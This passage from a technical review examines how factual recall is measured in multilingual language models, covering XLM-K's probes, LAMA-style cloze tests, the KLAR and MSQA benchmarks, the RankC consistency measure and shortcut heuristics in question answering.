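| XLM-R | 0.1 | 32 | 0.01 | 3 |
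| Trained with masked entity prediction only | 1.1 | 350 | – | – |
| Trained with object entailment only | – | – | 2.0 | 640 |
| XLM-K (both tasks) | 2.1 | 670 | 1.5 | 480 |

In this table, XLM-K does hundreds of times better than chance but still gets about 98 out of 100 questions wrong. With 32,000 options, a model can encode quite a lot about an entity, such as that it is a college in England, and still fail to rank the right answer first. Counting how often the right answer ranked in the top 10 or top 100 would show whether XLM-K was often close, but Jiang and colleagues report only how often it ranked first.

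The XLM-K paper concludes that the model has "great ability to capture the entity and relation knowledge". It also interprets the table as showing how the two tasks interact. Adding object entailment raised the XEP score from 1.1 to 2.1, which the paper suggests is because the task helps the model learn about entities. Adding masked entity prediction lowered the XOR score from 2.0 to 1.5, which it suggests is because information about relations became slightly weaker.

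These differences are hard to judge because Jiang and colleagues don't report the number of questions. A single correct answer would round to 0.01 per cent only if there were at least 6,667 questions, so the XOR set must be at least that large. If it had 10,000, XLM-R would have answered one correctly, and random guessing would get at least one right about 27 per cent of the time. XLM-K would have answered 150 correctly, and the model trained on object entailment alone would have answered 200. That is probably a real difference between those two models, though a second training run might give another result.

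The limit for XEP is much lower, at 667 questions. With 1,000 questions, scores of 1.1% and 2.1% would mean 11 and 21 right answers, and a difference of ten answers would be a risky basis for a theory of how the tasks interact.

### Did XLM-K learn facts?

The probes show that training on a task made the model better at that task. Whether they also show that XLM-K learned facts depends partly on whether the questions were new. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test sentences and triples out of the training data. If the model had trained on them, a right answer might just be a memory of a training example, and a score of 2 per cent would mean it remembered few of them. If the questions were new, the model must have got its right answers to XOR from something other than the tested triples. It could have met the fact in ordinary text, or used a general regularity, such as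 that English writers often went to English universities.

Zhou and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test. They trained a model that starts from XLM-R on 52 million triples in 87 languages, holding out a random tenth of the triples in each of the nine languages they tested. They removed any test triple whose reverse was in the training data. Given the names of a subject and a relation, the model produced the right object first for 27.3 per cent of English triples, from about 2.2 million possible entities. For triples whose subject or object had not appeared in training, the score fell to 17.2 per cent. That drop gives a rough idea of how much the model depends on the entity having appeared in training, but no such comparison is possible for XLM-K.

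The 27.3 per cent is not directly comparable with XLM-K's 1.5, despite the much longer list of candidates, because it comes from a test in which the subject and object names were in the same language and the model wrote the answer piece by piece instead of comparing vectors. Zhou and colleagues found that their model's raw vectors were not good enough to compare directly, even after training on all those triples. So a model may be able to write out a fact that a comparison of vectors fails to find, and a low XOR score is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

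The comparison with XLM-R has a similar problem. XLM-R has no projection layers or relation vectors. Jiang and colleagues added those for XLM-K, and they don't explain how they tested XLM-R without them. They could have compared its raw vectors, or attached new layers with random weights, which would scramble whatever XLM-R had learned. Oddly, the model trained only on masked entities has no XOR score in the table, presumably because it never learned relation vectors, but XLM-R has a score even though it never learned them either.

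XLM-R would do badly in either case, because its pre-training taught it to predict masked words, not to represent a whole text as a single vector that can be compared with others. *A Primer on Pretrained Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes whole-text vectors from such models as too poorly aligned across languages for good retrieval without further training. *English Contrastive Learning Can Learn Universal Cross-lingual Sentence Embeddings* (2022) reports that raw XLM-R and multilingual BERT are poor at judging how similar two sentences are. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) supports this explanation. Contrastive training on matched phrases greatly improved XLM-R's retrieval of documents across languages, but did little for Nomic, an encoder whose earlier training already included this kind of matching.

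XLM-R's scores of 0.1 and 0.01 therefore don't measure how much information about the entities it had stored. It may have stored a good deal that it could not output in this format. XLM-K's extra training used this format, so part of its lead must come from that training.

A fairer comparison would first give XLM-R some training in the format. Zhou and colleagues did something similar for their tests based on comparing vectors, putting XLM-R and their own model through the same short conversion, with 10,000 common English words and no facts. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Adapters for Enhanced Modeling of Multilingual Knowledge and Text*, went further and fine-tuned XLM-R on triples in five languages before testing whether it could find the objects of other triples. The base-size model got 5.9 per cent right in those five languages and 6.7 per cent in 15 more. These scores can't be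 compared directly with 0.01, because the lists of candidates were different from XLM-K's and contained names in one language. But they suggest that XLM-R can score well above zero once it has learned how to answer.

Hou and colleagues also show that two abilities are involved, knowing facts and matching entities across languages. They added small modules, called adapters, to the model and trained some to learn facts from triples and others to match an entity's names in different languages. In a comparison using multilingual BERT, the fact adapters were better at completing triples and the name adapters were better at finding the same entity in another language. The XLM-K probes need both abilities, since the question and the right description can be in different languages. A model would fail XOR if it knew where Adams studied but could not match a Hindi text with an English one, or if it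 could match the texts but did not know where Adams studied. Running the probes in a single language would help to separate the two abilities.

The model may not need to have stored a fact to answer an XOR question correctly. It is given a description of the subject, and the opening of a biography often names the person's birthplace, university or country. The description of the object may also mention the subject. The model could then choose by matching the two texts, so XOR is partly an open-book test. XEP is closer to a test of memory, but the sentence around the mask still gives clues, and the candidate descriptions supply facts that the model doesn't have to remember. Jiang and colleagues' closed-book tests in English, where XLM-K beat XLM-R on facts from Wikipedia, are better evidence of memory.

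### What the MLQA results add

The MLQA results are more informative about the value of the training, because Jiang and colleagues compared XLM-K with versions that each lacked one part. They fine-tuned each version on English questions four times from different random starting points and averaged the results over the seven languages.

| Version | MLQA F1 |
|---|---|
| XLM-R | 65.1 |
| More training on Wikipedia descriptions, masked words only | 65.6 |
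| Masked entity prediction, without descriptions in other languages | 65.9 |
| Masked entity prediction | 66.4 |
| Triples, but predicting the relation from the subject and object | 65.7 |
| Object entailment | 66.7 |
| XLM-K (both tasks) | 67.1 |

The second row is the important control, because XLM-K's extra training included a lot of Wikipedia text, which alone might have improved its reading. The control model was trained on the same sort of text by filling in ordinary masked words, and it gained only 0.5 points over XLM-R. XLM-K gained 2.0, so the other 1.5 points came from the two knowledge tasks. The standard deviation of XLM-K's score over the four runs was 0.3, so a gap of 1.5 is much too large to come from random variation in fine-tuning. XLM-K's lead of 0.4 over object entailment alone is less certain. All four runs began from the same pre-trained model, so the 0.3 doesn't include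 any variation from repeating the pre-training.

The version in the fifth row also used triples, but it had to name the relation between a given subject and object, with no list of candidates. It did almost no better than the control. The triples by themselves seem to have helped little on MLQA, and most of the benefit of object entailment seems to have come from having to pick one description out of thousands. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this task is simply harder. It is also the task that gives the model practice in matching texts across languages, so the result doesn't favour the idea that XLM-K reads better because it has stored more facts.

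The results for separate languages support the same conclusion. XLM-K's F1 rose by 0.7 in English, but by 3.4 in Arabic and 3.8 in Hindi. Among the models that Jiang and colleagues list, InfoXLM and ERNIE-M learned from translated sentences without any triples and did at least as well as XLM-K, scoring 67.9 and 68.7 on MLQA. But English had less room to improve, and a fact can be common in English text and rare in Hindi, so some of the gain in Hindi could still come from facts.

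Some evidence suggests a narrower effect, specific to entities. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another in 15 languages, XLM-K scored 74.8, against 74.2 for XLM-R and 74.5 for the control. InfoXLM, which uses translated sentences, reached 76.2. If XLM-K had learned to match languages in general, it should have done better here too. Jiang and colleagues argue that their method mainly helps with tasks that depend on knowledge, and the small gain on XNLI partly supports them. It is equally consistent with XLM-K having become better at recognising people and places in other languages, without remembering more about them.

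### Later work

No later study appears to have used XEP or XOR, so nobody has repeated the scores or compared a newer model with them. Researchers who later trained models on multilingual triples used other tests. Hou and colleagues used two existing collections of triples and matched names, which they extended to 22 languages. *Enhancing Multilingual Language Model with Massive Multilingual Knowledge Triples* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used tests of name recognition, fact retrieval and relation classification, plus a new test of logical reasoning.

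An encoder like Nomic, which has learned to match texts across languages, might well beat XLM-K on XEP and on a version of XOR with the relation written out in words. If it did so without any training on triples, that would strongly suggest that the probes mostly measure this kind of matching.

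## How is a model tested when it has no text to read from?

Closed-book tests of encoders use cloze prompts, which are sentences with a blank for the model to fill in. Unlike XOR, which gave XLM-K descriptions that it could match with each other, these prompts give the model no descriptions to match.

### LAMA: a triple becomes a sentence with a blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced the method with a test set called LAMA. It works like this:

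1. Take a triple, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence).
2. Put the subject into a handwritten template for the relation, which gives "Dante was born in ___."
3. Have the model score every word in a fixed list of about 21,000 as a filler for the blank.
4. Count the fact as known if "Florence" comes first.

The score is P@1, averaged over relations. If a triple has several true objects, the testers remove all but the one being tested from the ranking, so preferring another true object doesn't lower the model's score.

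LAMA has about 51,000 English facts. Most come from T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia sentences, which supplies 34,039 facts on 41 relations. Another 5,527 come from Google-RE, which covers places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. Because Google-RE has no dates of death, a model can confuse birth and death years here only by giving the death year when asked for the birth year.

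The larger English BERT scored 32.3 per cent on T-REx. It did far better on relations with one answer per subject and one subject per answer, such as capitals (74.5 per cent), than on relations with many of each (24.3 per cent). The right word was among its top ten for about 60 per cent of the facts. Its wrong answers were usually of the right type, such as another city, but some were related-attribute errors. For "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___", where the expected answer was "Philippines", BERT ranked Manila first, the Philippines second and February third.

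Petroni and colleagues regard these scores as a lower bound on the facts a model can recall, since a different wording might have produced the correct answer. They also accepted only single-token answers, which does limited harm in English but makes the method almost useless in some other languages.

### Three multilingual successors

Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, wrote fill-in-the-blank (cloze) prompts in 23 languages, including English, Yoruba and Ilokano. Of their 23,142 Chinese facts, only 210 have a one-token answer. Kassner and colleagues' mLAMA test covers more languages, using machine-translated templates. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, built KLAR for generative models, mainly to study where inside a model an answer goes wrong.

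| Test | Languages | Facts | Answers longer than one token | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | English | about 51,000 | Left out | The right word ranks first among about 21,000 |
| X-FACTR | 23 | 45,684 in English, 4,053 in Ilokano | The model fills different numbers of blanks and keeps its most confident answer | Any true object, under any name that Wikidata lists for it |
| mLAMA | 53 | 37,498 in English, on average 43 per cent of the triples elsewhere | The score is the average log probability of the tokens | The right object ranks first among all objects of that relation |
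| KLAR | 17 | 2,619 in every language | The model writes the answer | The whole answer is right |

X-FACTR uses a program to inflect words to fit the sentence. In Russian, for example, "was born" changes with the person's gender, and the place name after it changes its ending. Answer length is harder to handle because the model isn't told it in advance. The model fills one blank, then two, and so on up to five or ten, depending on the language. Each attempt's confidence score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and the attempt with the highest score is used as the answer.

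*X-FACTR* illustrates this with the Spanish prompt "Bloomberg L.P. fue fundada en ___" ("Bloomberg L.P. was founded in ___"). With one blank the model wrote "2012", with a confidence of −1.90. With two it wrote "Nueva York" (−0.61), and with three "EE. UU", the Spanish abbreviation for the United States (−1.82). The final answer was "Nueva York", which had the highest confidence and is the expected answer.

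The other two attempts show how easily the wording can lead to a wrong answer. The phrase for "founded in" can introduce a place or a year, as it can in English. The company was founded in 1981, so "2012" is false as well as the wrong type of answer, but "1981" would have been true and still scored zero. "EE. UU" is also true, but it counts as wrong because the triple names the city. A tester who saw only the final answer could not tell whether the model lacked the fact or had understood the blank differently.

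Multilingual BERT got 13.6 per cent of the English facts right and 2.5 per cent of the Chinese ones with the simplest way of filling the blanks. Filling the blank with the most confident prediction first raised the Chinese score to 6.8 per cent. When Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues told the model how many blanks to fill, accuracy rose by 75 per cent on average, so a good part of the failure came from choosing the wrong number of blanks.

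They also sorted several hundred answers in English, Spanish and Greek by hand. These are the shares of all the answers, including the correct ones, for the types that matter most here:

| Type of answer | English (%) | Spanish (%) | Greek (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.9 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Repeats the subject | 22.2 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| Wrong entity | 16.7 | 29.1 | 18.7 |
| Wrong type, such as a date for a place | 7.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
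| Related concept, such as a country for a city | 7.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The last two rows make up about 19 per cent of the wrong answers in English, 9 per cent in Spanish and 2 per cent in Greek. The "related concept" row comes closest to related-attribute errors. One example is answering "Germany" when the correct answer was the German town where the saxophonist Christof Lauer used to work. Answers of the wrong type are often simply false. Over a quarter of the model's answers in Greek were uninformative words such as "which", so the low Greek figures don't mean that it was more precise in that language.

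Kassner and colleagues avoid most of these problems by giving the model a closed list of answers. For "was born in", the candidates are all the birthplaces in the test, so the model can't answer with a year. This raised P@1 on longer answers from 0.03 to 0.17. It also hides one kind of error, because a model that would have answered with a year is now marked correct if it ranks the right city highest. The model can still give a person's place of death as the place of birth, since both are cities.

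KLAR puts every question in the form "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:", so that a generative model can answer by continuing the text. Wang and colleagues also dropped relations with several right answers, such as which countries border a given country. They judge the whole answer because a wrong answer can begin with the same token as the right one. When they asked BLOOM, an open multilingual model, in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, it answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). Both names begin with the token 南 ("south"), so a test that checked only the first token would have marked the answer correct.

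Later papers have kept KLAR's questions but changed how answers are scored and which facts and languages are included. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses 1,742 of the facts in five languages. Each prompt begins with three solved examples, the model may write up to ten tokens, and its answer counts as correct if it begins with the expected answer. This rule is practical, but it would accept "Nigeria" when the right answer is "Niger". *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) uses 1,197 facts in 12 languages, so two scores "on KLAR" may come from rather different tests.

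### What XLM-K recalls in English

Jiang, Liang and colleagues tested XLM-K on LAMA in English and left the multilingual versions to later work. Their results on Google-RE can be compared with those of Petroni and colleagues, who used the same numbers of facts. The "control" is again the version with extra Wikipedia training but no knowledge tasks. The last column shows the best score possible when every question about a relation gets the same answer.

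| Relation | Facts | XLM-R | Control | XLM-K | English BERT (large) | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 16.1 | 4.6 |
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Place of death | 765 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 6.8 |

XLM-K named about 130 places of death correctly, against about 61 for XLM-R, and the control shows that training on more Wikipedia text explains little of this gain. On dates, XLM-K barely improved, with about 18 correct years against about 11 for XLM-R. Both models did worse than they would have by giving the same year for all 1,825 questions. XLM-K's training on triples probably gave it no practice with dates.

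This is better evidence of memory than XOR. Many of the tested facts were probably among XLM-K's training triples, which is fine for a test of whether it stored them. But the improvement could also come from better guessing, since a model that has seen millions of people paired with birthplaces may have learned which kinds of names go with which cities.

### Right answers that are guesses

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how often the answers in the T-REx part of LAMA could be guessed without a language model. They fitted two very simple programs to a separate set of Wikidata triples that contained none of the tested facts. One always gave the most common answer for the relation and got 17.3 per cent right. The other also used the words in the subject's name and got 24.6 per cent. BERT scored 31.1 per cent on the same test with the original prompts.

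Some relations are easy because one answer dominates. French is the answer for 60 per cent of the native-language facts, and Antarctica for 72 per cent of the continent facts. In other relations, the subject's name reveals the answer. The second program got 62 per cent of the manufacturers right by learning, for example, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

Other researchers had tried to tighten the lower bound by using extra triples as training examples to search for better prompts. Zhong and colleagues developed a stronger search method, which raised BERT's score from 31.1 to 48.6. To test whether the prompts were drawing facts out of BERT or had themselves learned patterns in the training triples, they repeated the search on versions of BERT with some or all of the weights replaced by random numbers. These networks had no facts to recall, but the prompts still produced some correct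 answers.

They then split LAMA into *easy* facts, which such controls can predict, and *hard* facts, which they can't. Their prompts beat the earlier ones on both parts, so the higher score came partly from better guessing and partly from better recall. The split doesn't show that BERT guessed the easy facts, since it may well have stored them too.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to tell the cases apart for individual answers. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know about the author, or may only have noticed a Swedish-sounding name. Their method asks three things of an answer:

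- *Is it a fact at all?* The answer must be of the right type, such as a place for "born in".
- *Is the model confident?* The answer must be among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. Otherwise they treat it as guesswork.
- *Could the model have used a shortcut?* The shortcuts are words shared by subject and answer, the sound of a person's name, and a favourite answer that the prompt produces whoever the subject is.

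To find out what shortcuts look like, researchers asked the models about invented people, because a confident answer about someone who doesn't exist cannot come from memory. They counted an answer as exact recall only if it was correct and confident, showed no sign of a shortcut, and was about a subject with enough Wikipedia page views that the model had probably learned the fact.

They also examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an early generative model, completes correctly and that researchers had therefore often used as examples of what it knows. They judged that 510 of these completions probably rested on shortcuts, and that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts because their subjects were too obscure, based on page views. At least 42 per cent of the "known" facts were therefore doubtful. The figure of 365 is less certain than the 510 because page views only roughly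 indicate how often a fact appears in training text.

In multilingual tests, a model can guess an answer from the language of the prompt. Kassner and colleagues found that multilingual BERT, when asked where things were created, answered "Italy" 167 times in Italian and 56 times in English for the same triples. Because the facts were the same, at most one of these counts can reflect factual recall. The bias also produces correct answers when something does come from Italy, so a correct answer to an Italian prompt about an Italian film is weak evidence of recall.

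One way to reduce this bias is to ask in every language and take the most common answer. That raised multilingual BERT's score from 35.0 to 41.1, and from 25.7 to 32.1 on the version of LAMA without names that give the answer away. The second gain is more convincing, though the most common answer can still be wrong.

### Measuring agreement between languages

A model can have the same accuracy in two languages and know different facts in each. Researchers therefore also measure cross-lingual consistency, usually in one of two ways. The simpler measure is the overlap of correct answers:

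overlap = facts right in both languages / facts right in at least one

Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues found little overlap between the facts that multilingual BERT got right in different languages. The overlap was largest between English and Dutch, at 34 per cent. Of the facts the model got right in at least one language, half were right in only one and 3 per cent were right in more than five. In most of that 3 per cent, the subject's name contains the answer. When asked who developed the messaging service Tencent QQ, the model answered "QQ" in English but correctly named Tencent in Chinese, probably because Chinese text mentions the company more often.

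Wang and colleagues used overlap to measure consistency between languages on KLAR. They found it was low between distant languages, especially those in non-Latin scripts such as Arabic, Chinese and Korean. LLaMA2, with seven billion parameters and mostly English training data, was generally more consistent than the much smaller BLOOM-560M, whose training data were more balanced across languages. The models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

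Overlap has two weaknesses as a measure of consistency. It depends on accuracy, so a model that gets 60 facts right in English and 30 in Hindi cannot score above 50 per cent, even if all 30 are among the 60. It also counts only correct answers, so a model that says in both English and Chinese that Toronto is the capital of Canada gets no credit for being consistent.

RankC, from *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), avoids this by comparing whole rankings. The model scores the same M candidate answers in both languages, and each language gets a list from most to least likely. For each depth j, let Aⱼ be the share of the top j candidates that the two lists have in common:

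Aⱼ = (candidates in the top j of both lists) / j

wⱼ = exp(M − j) / Σₖ exp(M − k)

RankC = Σⱼ wⱼ Aⱼ

The weights fall quickly down the list so that agreement on likely answers counts for more, as *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) explains. Suppose the English list is Ottawa, Toronto, Montreal and the Chinese list is Toronto, Ottawa, Montreal. The first answers differ, so A₁ is 0, but the top two and top three contain the same cities, so A₂ and A₃ are 1. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives a RankC of 0.33. If both lists had the same order, RankC would be 1. With a long list of candidates, the first place gets about 63 per cent of the weight.

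The 2023 paper found that some language pairs with high RankC had looked inconsistent on overlap only because the model was inaccurate in them. Wang and colleagues rejected RankC for KLAR because the original version relies on the next token, which misled testers about Vinson Massif. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) ranks the candidate answers by their average likelihood, so the measure depends less on a single token.

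A model can be consistent across languages and still be wrong. If it gave somebody's birth year as the death year in every language, it would score very well on RankC. But the pattern would help in finding the cause, since an error that stays the same in ten languages is unlikely to come from the change of language.

### Errors that translation puts into the questions

A bad translation of the question may also cause a gap between English and another language. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues had native speakers check finished X-FACTR prompts. The speakers accepted 98 per cent in Spanish, 91 per cent in Yoruba, 87 per cent in Greek and 82 per cent in both Marathi and Russian. Most faults were awkward phrasing or wording that did not fit every sense of the relation.

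Such faults seem to have mattered little for the older models. Kassner and colleagues had native speakers correct the machine-translated templates in three languages. P@1 rose from 18.1 to 19.4 in German and from 5.4 to 6.2 in Hindi, and stayed at 0.4 in Japanese. Across 14 languages, their machine-translated templates did slightly better than the handwritten ones from X-FACTR, at 0.24 against 0.23. The closed list of candidates probably helped, since a model can still rank the right city above the others when the sentence is clumsy.

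For KLAR, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate the templates, then checked them by hand or by translating them back into English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of KLAR still found wrong answers in the key, translation errors and missing languages. Its researchers kept the subjects and relations but checked every answer against Wikidata, with Wikipedia as a fallback, and when a subject had several right answers, gave each its own entry.

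These faults matter more as models improve. Suppose 3 per cent of the questions have a wrong answer key or a garbled translation, and models lose the point on all of them. Those questions would account for about 4 per cent of the errors of a model that scores 20 per cent, but 60 per cent for one that scores 95 per cent.

### MSQA: questions that nobody translated

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids translation by having native speakers write new questions in each language, using local sources on history, beliefs, customs, language and cultural products. It has 1,064 questions in English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. Each is meant to have one short answer that doesn't change over time.

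They put every question to 21 models five times, with no text to consult. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each reply contained the expected answer, allowing for other spellings and names. A model can also decline to answer. The main score, F, takes account of this by combining the share of all replies that are correct with the share of attempted answers that are correct:

F = 2 × correct × correct when attempted / (correct + correct when attempted)

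| Model | Correct (%) | No answer (%) | Wrong (%) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 | 26.2 |

The model that judged the answers was also one of the models tested, and it scored highest. Chen and colleagues had people check 600 of its decisions on three models' answers. Its decisions matched theirs 98 per cent of the time, and it graded its own answers no more leniently than the others'.

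The question writers could try out drafts on commercial models, and reviewers rechecked questions that models got right too often, sometimes replacing them. This deliberately made the test harder, so the low scores don't mean that these models know only half of what they should. The test is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much any of them knows.

Comparisons between languages are also risky because the questions differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F of 77.1 in Russian and 52.8 in Japanese, but the Japanese set has more of the difficult historical questions. In Chinese, Claude Opus 4.7 had an F of 11.3, compared with 43.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model declined to answer more than twice as often overall, which F penalises, so the drop is more likely due to caution than to lost knowledge.

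A separate check on MSQA helps show whether the language of the question is the obstacle. Translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. If the models had known most of these facts but couldn't recall them when asked in Thai or Korean, the gain should have been much bigger. The facts are probably rare in the training data. Chen and colleagues looked for direct evidence in English for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43.

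They sorted about 43,500 wrong replies into six types:

| Error type | Share (%) | A question of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong practice, belief or symbol | 47.3 | The name of a Portuguese embroidery technique in gold and silver thread |
| Wrong historical event or period | 21.1 | The Brazilian event that the Republic recast as a struggle against the monarchy |
| Wrong local term or idiom | 19.0 | A Brazilian idiom for anger and irritation |
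| Wrong number, date or statistic | 6.6 | How often mourners strike a gong at a Murut funeral in Malaysia |
| Expression taken literally | 3.3 | A Portuguese expression for a quiet person |
| Wrong law or institution | 2.6 | An article of the French social security code |

They describe the most common error as swapping a custom or object for a similar one, which differs from giving the wrong attribute of the right entity. But they assigned error types partly by what the question asked for and the form of the expected answer, so a wrong reply to a question about a date would tend to count as a date error whether the model gave a related date or a random one. The share of each error type therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, which may be why the shares look so similar across all 21 models. We can't tell from these shares how often a model gave the correct date of a different event.

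Some of the errors may be faults in the test. Portuguese surely has more than one idiom for anger, so a model could be marked wrong for giving a valid one. The paper's example of a date error is a question about when Brazil was raised to a united kingdom with Portugal. The expected answer is given as 1916, but the correct year is 1815. This may be only a misprint in the paper, but if MSQA's answer key has the same mistake, every model that answered 1815 was marked wrong.

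## When a model gives the birth year for the death year, has it misread or misremembered?

In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues list four MLQA questions that XLM-K answered correctly but their control model, trained without the knowledge tasks, got wrong. Two of the control's errors are the examples that opened this report: it gave a birth year instead of a death year, and a region instead of a country. All four questions were in Chinese, and the texts were in English.

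### Four wrong answers with the right one on the page

| What the Chinese question asks | The relevant English words | XLM-K (correct) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which year did "Vasilyevich" die? | "May 10, 1879 – May 25, 1926" | 1926 | 1879 |
| In which country is Dang? | "a district in the state of Gujarat in India" | India | Gujarat |
| Which country is known for its Arabs and Muslims? | "Sunni Muslims make up between 69–74% of Syria's population" | Syria | Sunni |
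| What is Britney Spears's third album called? | "for her third studio album, Britney" | Britney | I'm Not a Girl, Not Yet a Woman |

The first, second and fourth are related-attribute errors. The control gave a real year from the man's life, the state that Dang is in, and the title of a Britney Spears song. The third is a different kind of mistake, because Sunni Islam is a branch of a religion, not a country. Its question is also poor, because many countries have Arabs and Muslims, and only the text makes Syria the expected answer.

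Jiang and colleagues translate the first question as "What year did Symon Petliura die?", but the Chinese doesn't contain the name of Petliura, a Ukrainian politician. It has only his patronymic, a middle name formed from the father's first name, in Cyrillic letters and in the Russian spelling *Васильевич*. The English text has the Ukrainian spelling, *Васильович*. Huge numbers of men share that patronymic, so nobody could answer this question from memory alone. A model has to use the text to work out who the question is about, and the year of death is only a few words from the patronymic there.

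In the control, the model might have understood only half of the question, which uses 哪一年 ("which year") and 去世 ("passed away"). If it understood the first phrase but not the second, it would look for a year near the patronymic and have no reason to prefer 1926 to 1879. The sentence giving the dates doesn't contain the word "died", so a reader has to know that the second date in brackets after a name is the date of death.

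There are also only four examples, all favouring XLM-K, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. Two separately trained models will each get many questions right that the other gets wrong, so there must also be questions that the control got right and XLM-K got wrong.

The paper's MLQA scores can't fill this gap because they cover only questions and texts in the same language, while all four examples pair Chinese questions with English texts. For Chinese questions on Chinese texts, XLM-K's exact-match score was 38.8 and XLM-R's was 38.5, so XLM-K got about 15 more answers exactly right in every 5,000.

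### Did XLM-K know the answers?

Jiang and colleagues take the examples as evidence that XLM-K had learned the facts. They write that its knowledge tasks taught it entities like Petliura and relationships like the triple (Symon Petliura, date of death, May 25 1926). On this view, the control picked the wrong one of two candidate years, and XLM-K picked the right one because it had already learned roughly when Petliura died.

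Alternatively, both models may have relied only on the text, and XLM-K used it better. The control would then have marked a nearby phrase of roughly the right type, such as a year or a place, without identifying how it related to the question. XLM-K's training included a lot of matching texts across languages, which could help it interpret a Chinese question about an English text even if it had stored nothing about Petliura.

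The order of the answers in the examples fits the alternative. In all four texts, as printed, the control's wrong answer comes before the right one. 1879 precedes 1926, Gujarat precedes India, "Sunni" is the first word of its passage, and the song title opens the text about the song. If order made no difference, this would happen one time in 16. Four hand-picked examples give only a hint, but this is what one would expect from a model that marks the first plausible candidate.

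The closed-book results are stronger evidence, at least on dates. With no text to read, XLM-K got only about 18 of 1,825 birth years right (1.0 per cent). The control got about 13, so the knowledge tasks added about five. If death years are similar, XLM-K is unlikely to have learned Petliura's from those tasks.

This isn't conclusive, because the closed-book test asked about births, not deaths, and its score is only a lower bound on what XLM-K could recall. XLM-K might also have been able to recognise 1926 as the right year on the page even if it couldn't have produced it from memory. Jiang and colleagues do report one success, in which XLM-K correctly completed "Tasila Mwale (born ___)" with 1984, where XLM-R put "in". But XLM-R's answer mainly shows that it didn't treat the blank as a year, and 1984 is a fairly safe guess for a living person.

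Their explanation is more plausible for Dang. Countries have Wikipedia pages, so a triple linking Dang to India could have been in XLM-K's training, and the knowledge tasks improved its closed-book scores on places. But a model can also answer the question from more general knowledge, that India is a country and Gujarat is a state, without having learned anything about Dang.

### Shortcuts in reading models

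Researchers had documented this sort of superficial reading in English well before XLM-K. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) examines three tricks that let a model answer extractive questions without really understanding them:

- *Answer position*: look in the first sentence of the text.
- *Word matching*: look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
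- *Type matching*: work out what type of thing the question wants, such as a person or a date, and mark the phrase of that type.

For each trick, a simple rule sorts a dataset's questions into those the trick can solve and those it can't. Type matching, for example, solves a question only when the text contains a single phrase of the right type, because it gives no way to choose among several.

By that rule, type matching can't solve the Petliura question, because even the shortened text in the appendix contains five years, including 1917, when the Russian Empire fell, and 1918 and 1921, when Ukraine's brief sovereignty began and ended. But finding the closest match to the question's wording and taking the next year would give the control's answer, 1879. The Cyrillic patronymic is the only part of the question that nearly matches anything in the text, and 1879 is the first year after it.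 The same method would have correctly answered a question about his birth year.

Models seem to pick up these tricks because they work. Type matching, for instance, may be one reason MLQA's "when" questions were easier than average for XLM. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) uses two synthetic datasets with labels for which questions a shortcut can solve. Models learned those questions earlier than the harder ones, and when the training set contained a high share of them, they made less progress on the harder ones later. This could well apply to XLM-K and its control, since Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned them for only two passes through an English training set. But it doesn't explain why XLM-K did better than the control, because both had the same fine-tuning.

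### How common are these errors now?

There are a few counts of related errors in newer models, but they measure rather different things.

*FactNet* (2026), a paper about a large multilingual collection of facts, includes a closed-book test of 2,000 of them. A typical question is when Albert Einstein was born. Of the wrong answers, 34 per cent confused one entity with another, 28 per cent substituted one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date, and 24 per cent distorted a value, such as by giving the wrong number with the right unit.

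That would make this report's main example one of the most common closed-book errors, but 28 per cent is probably too high for errors of this kind alone. Only a quarter of the questions were about time. For 28 per cent of all errors to be true dates of the wrong event, models would have had to fail on the date questions unusually often and almost never give a date that was simply false. It seems more likely that the category includes other kinds of wrong dates.

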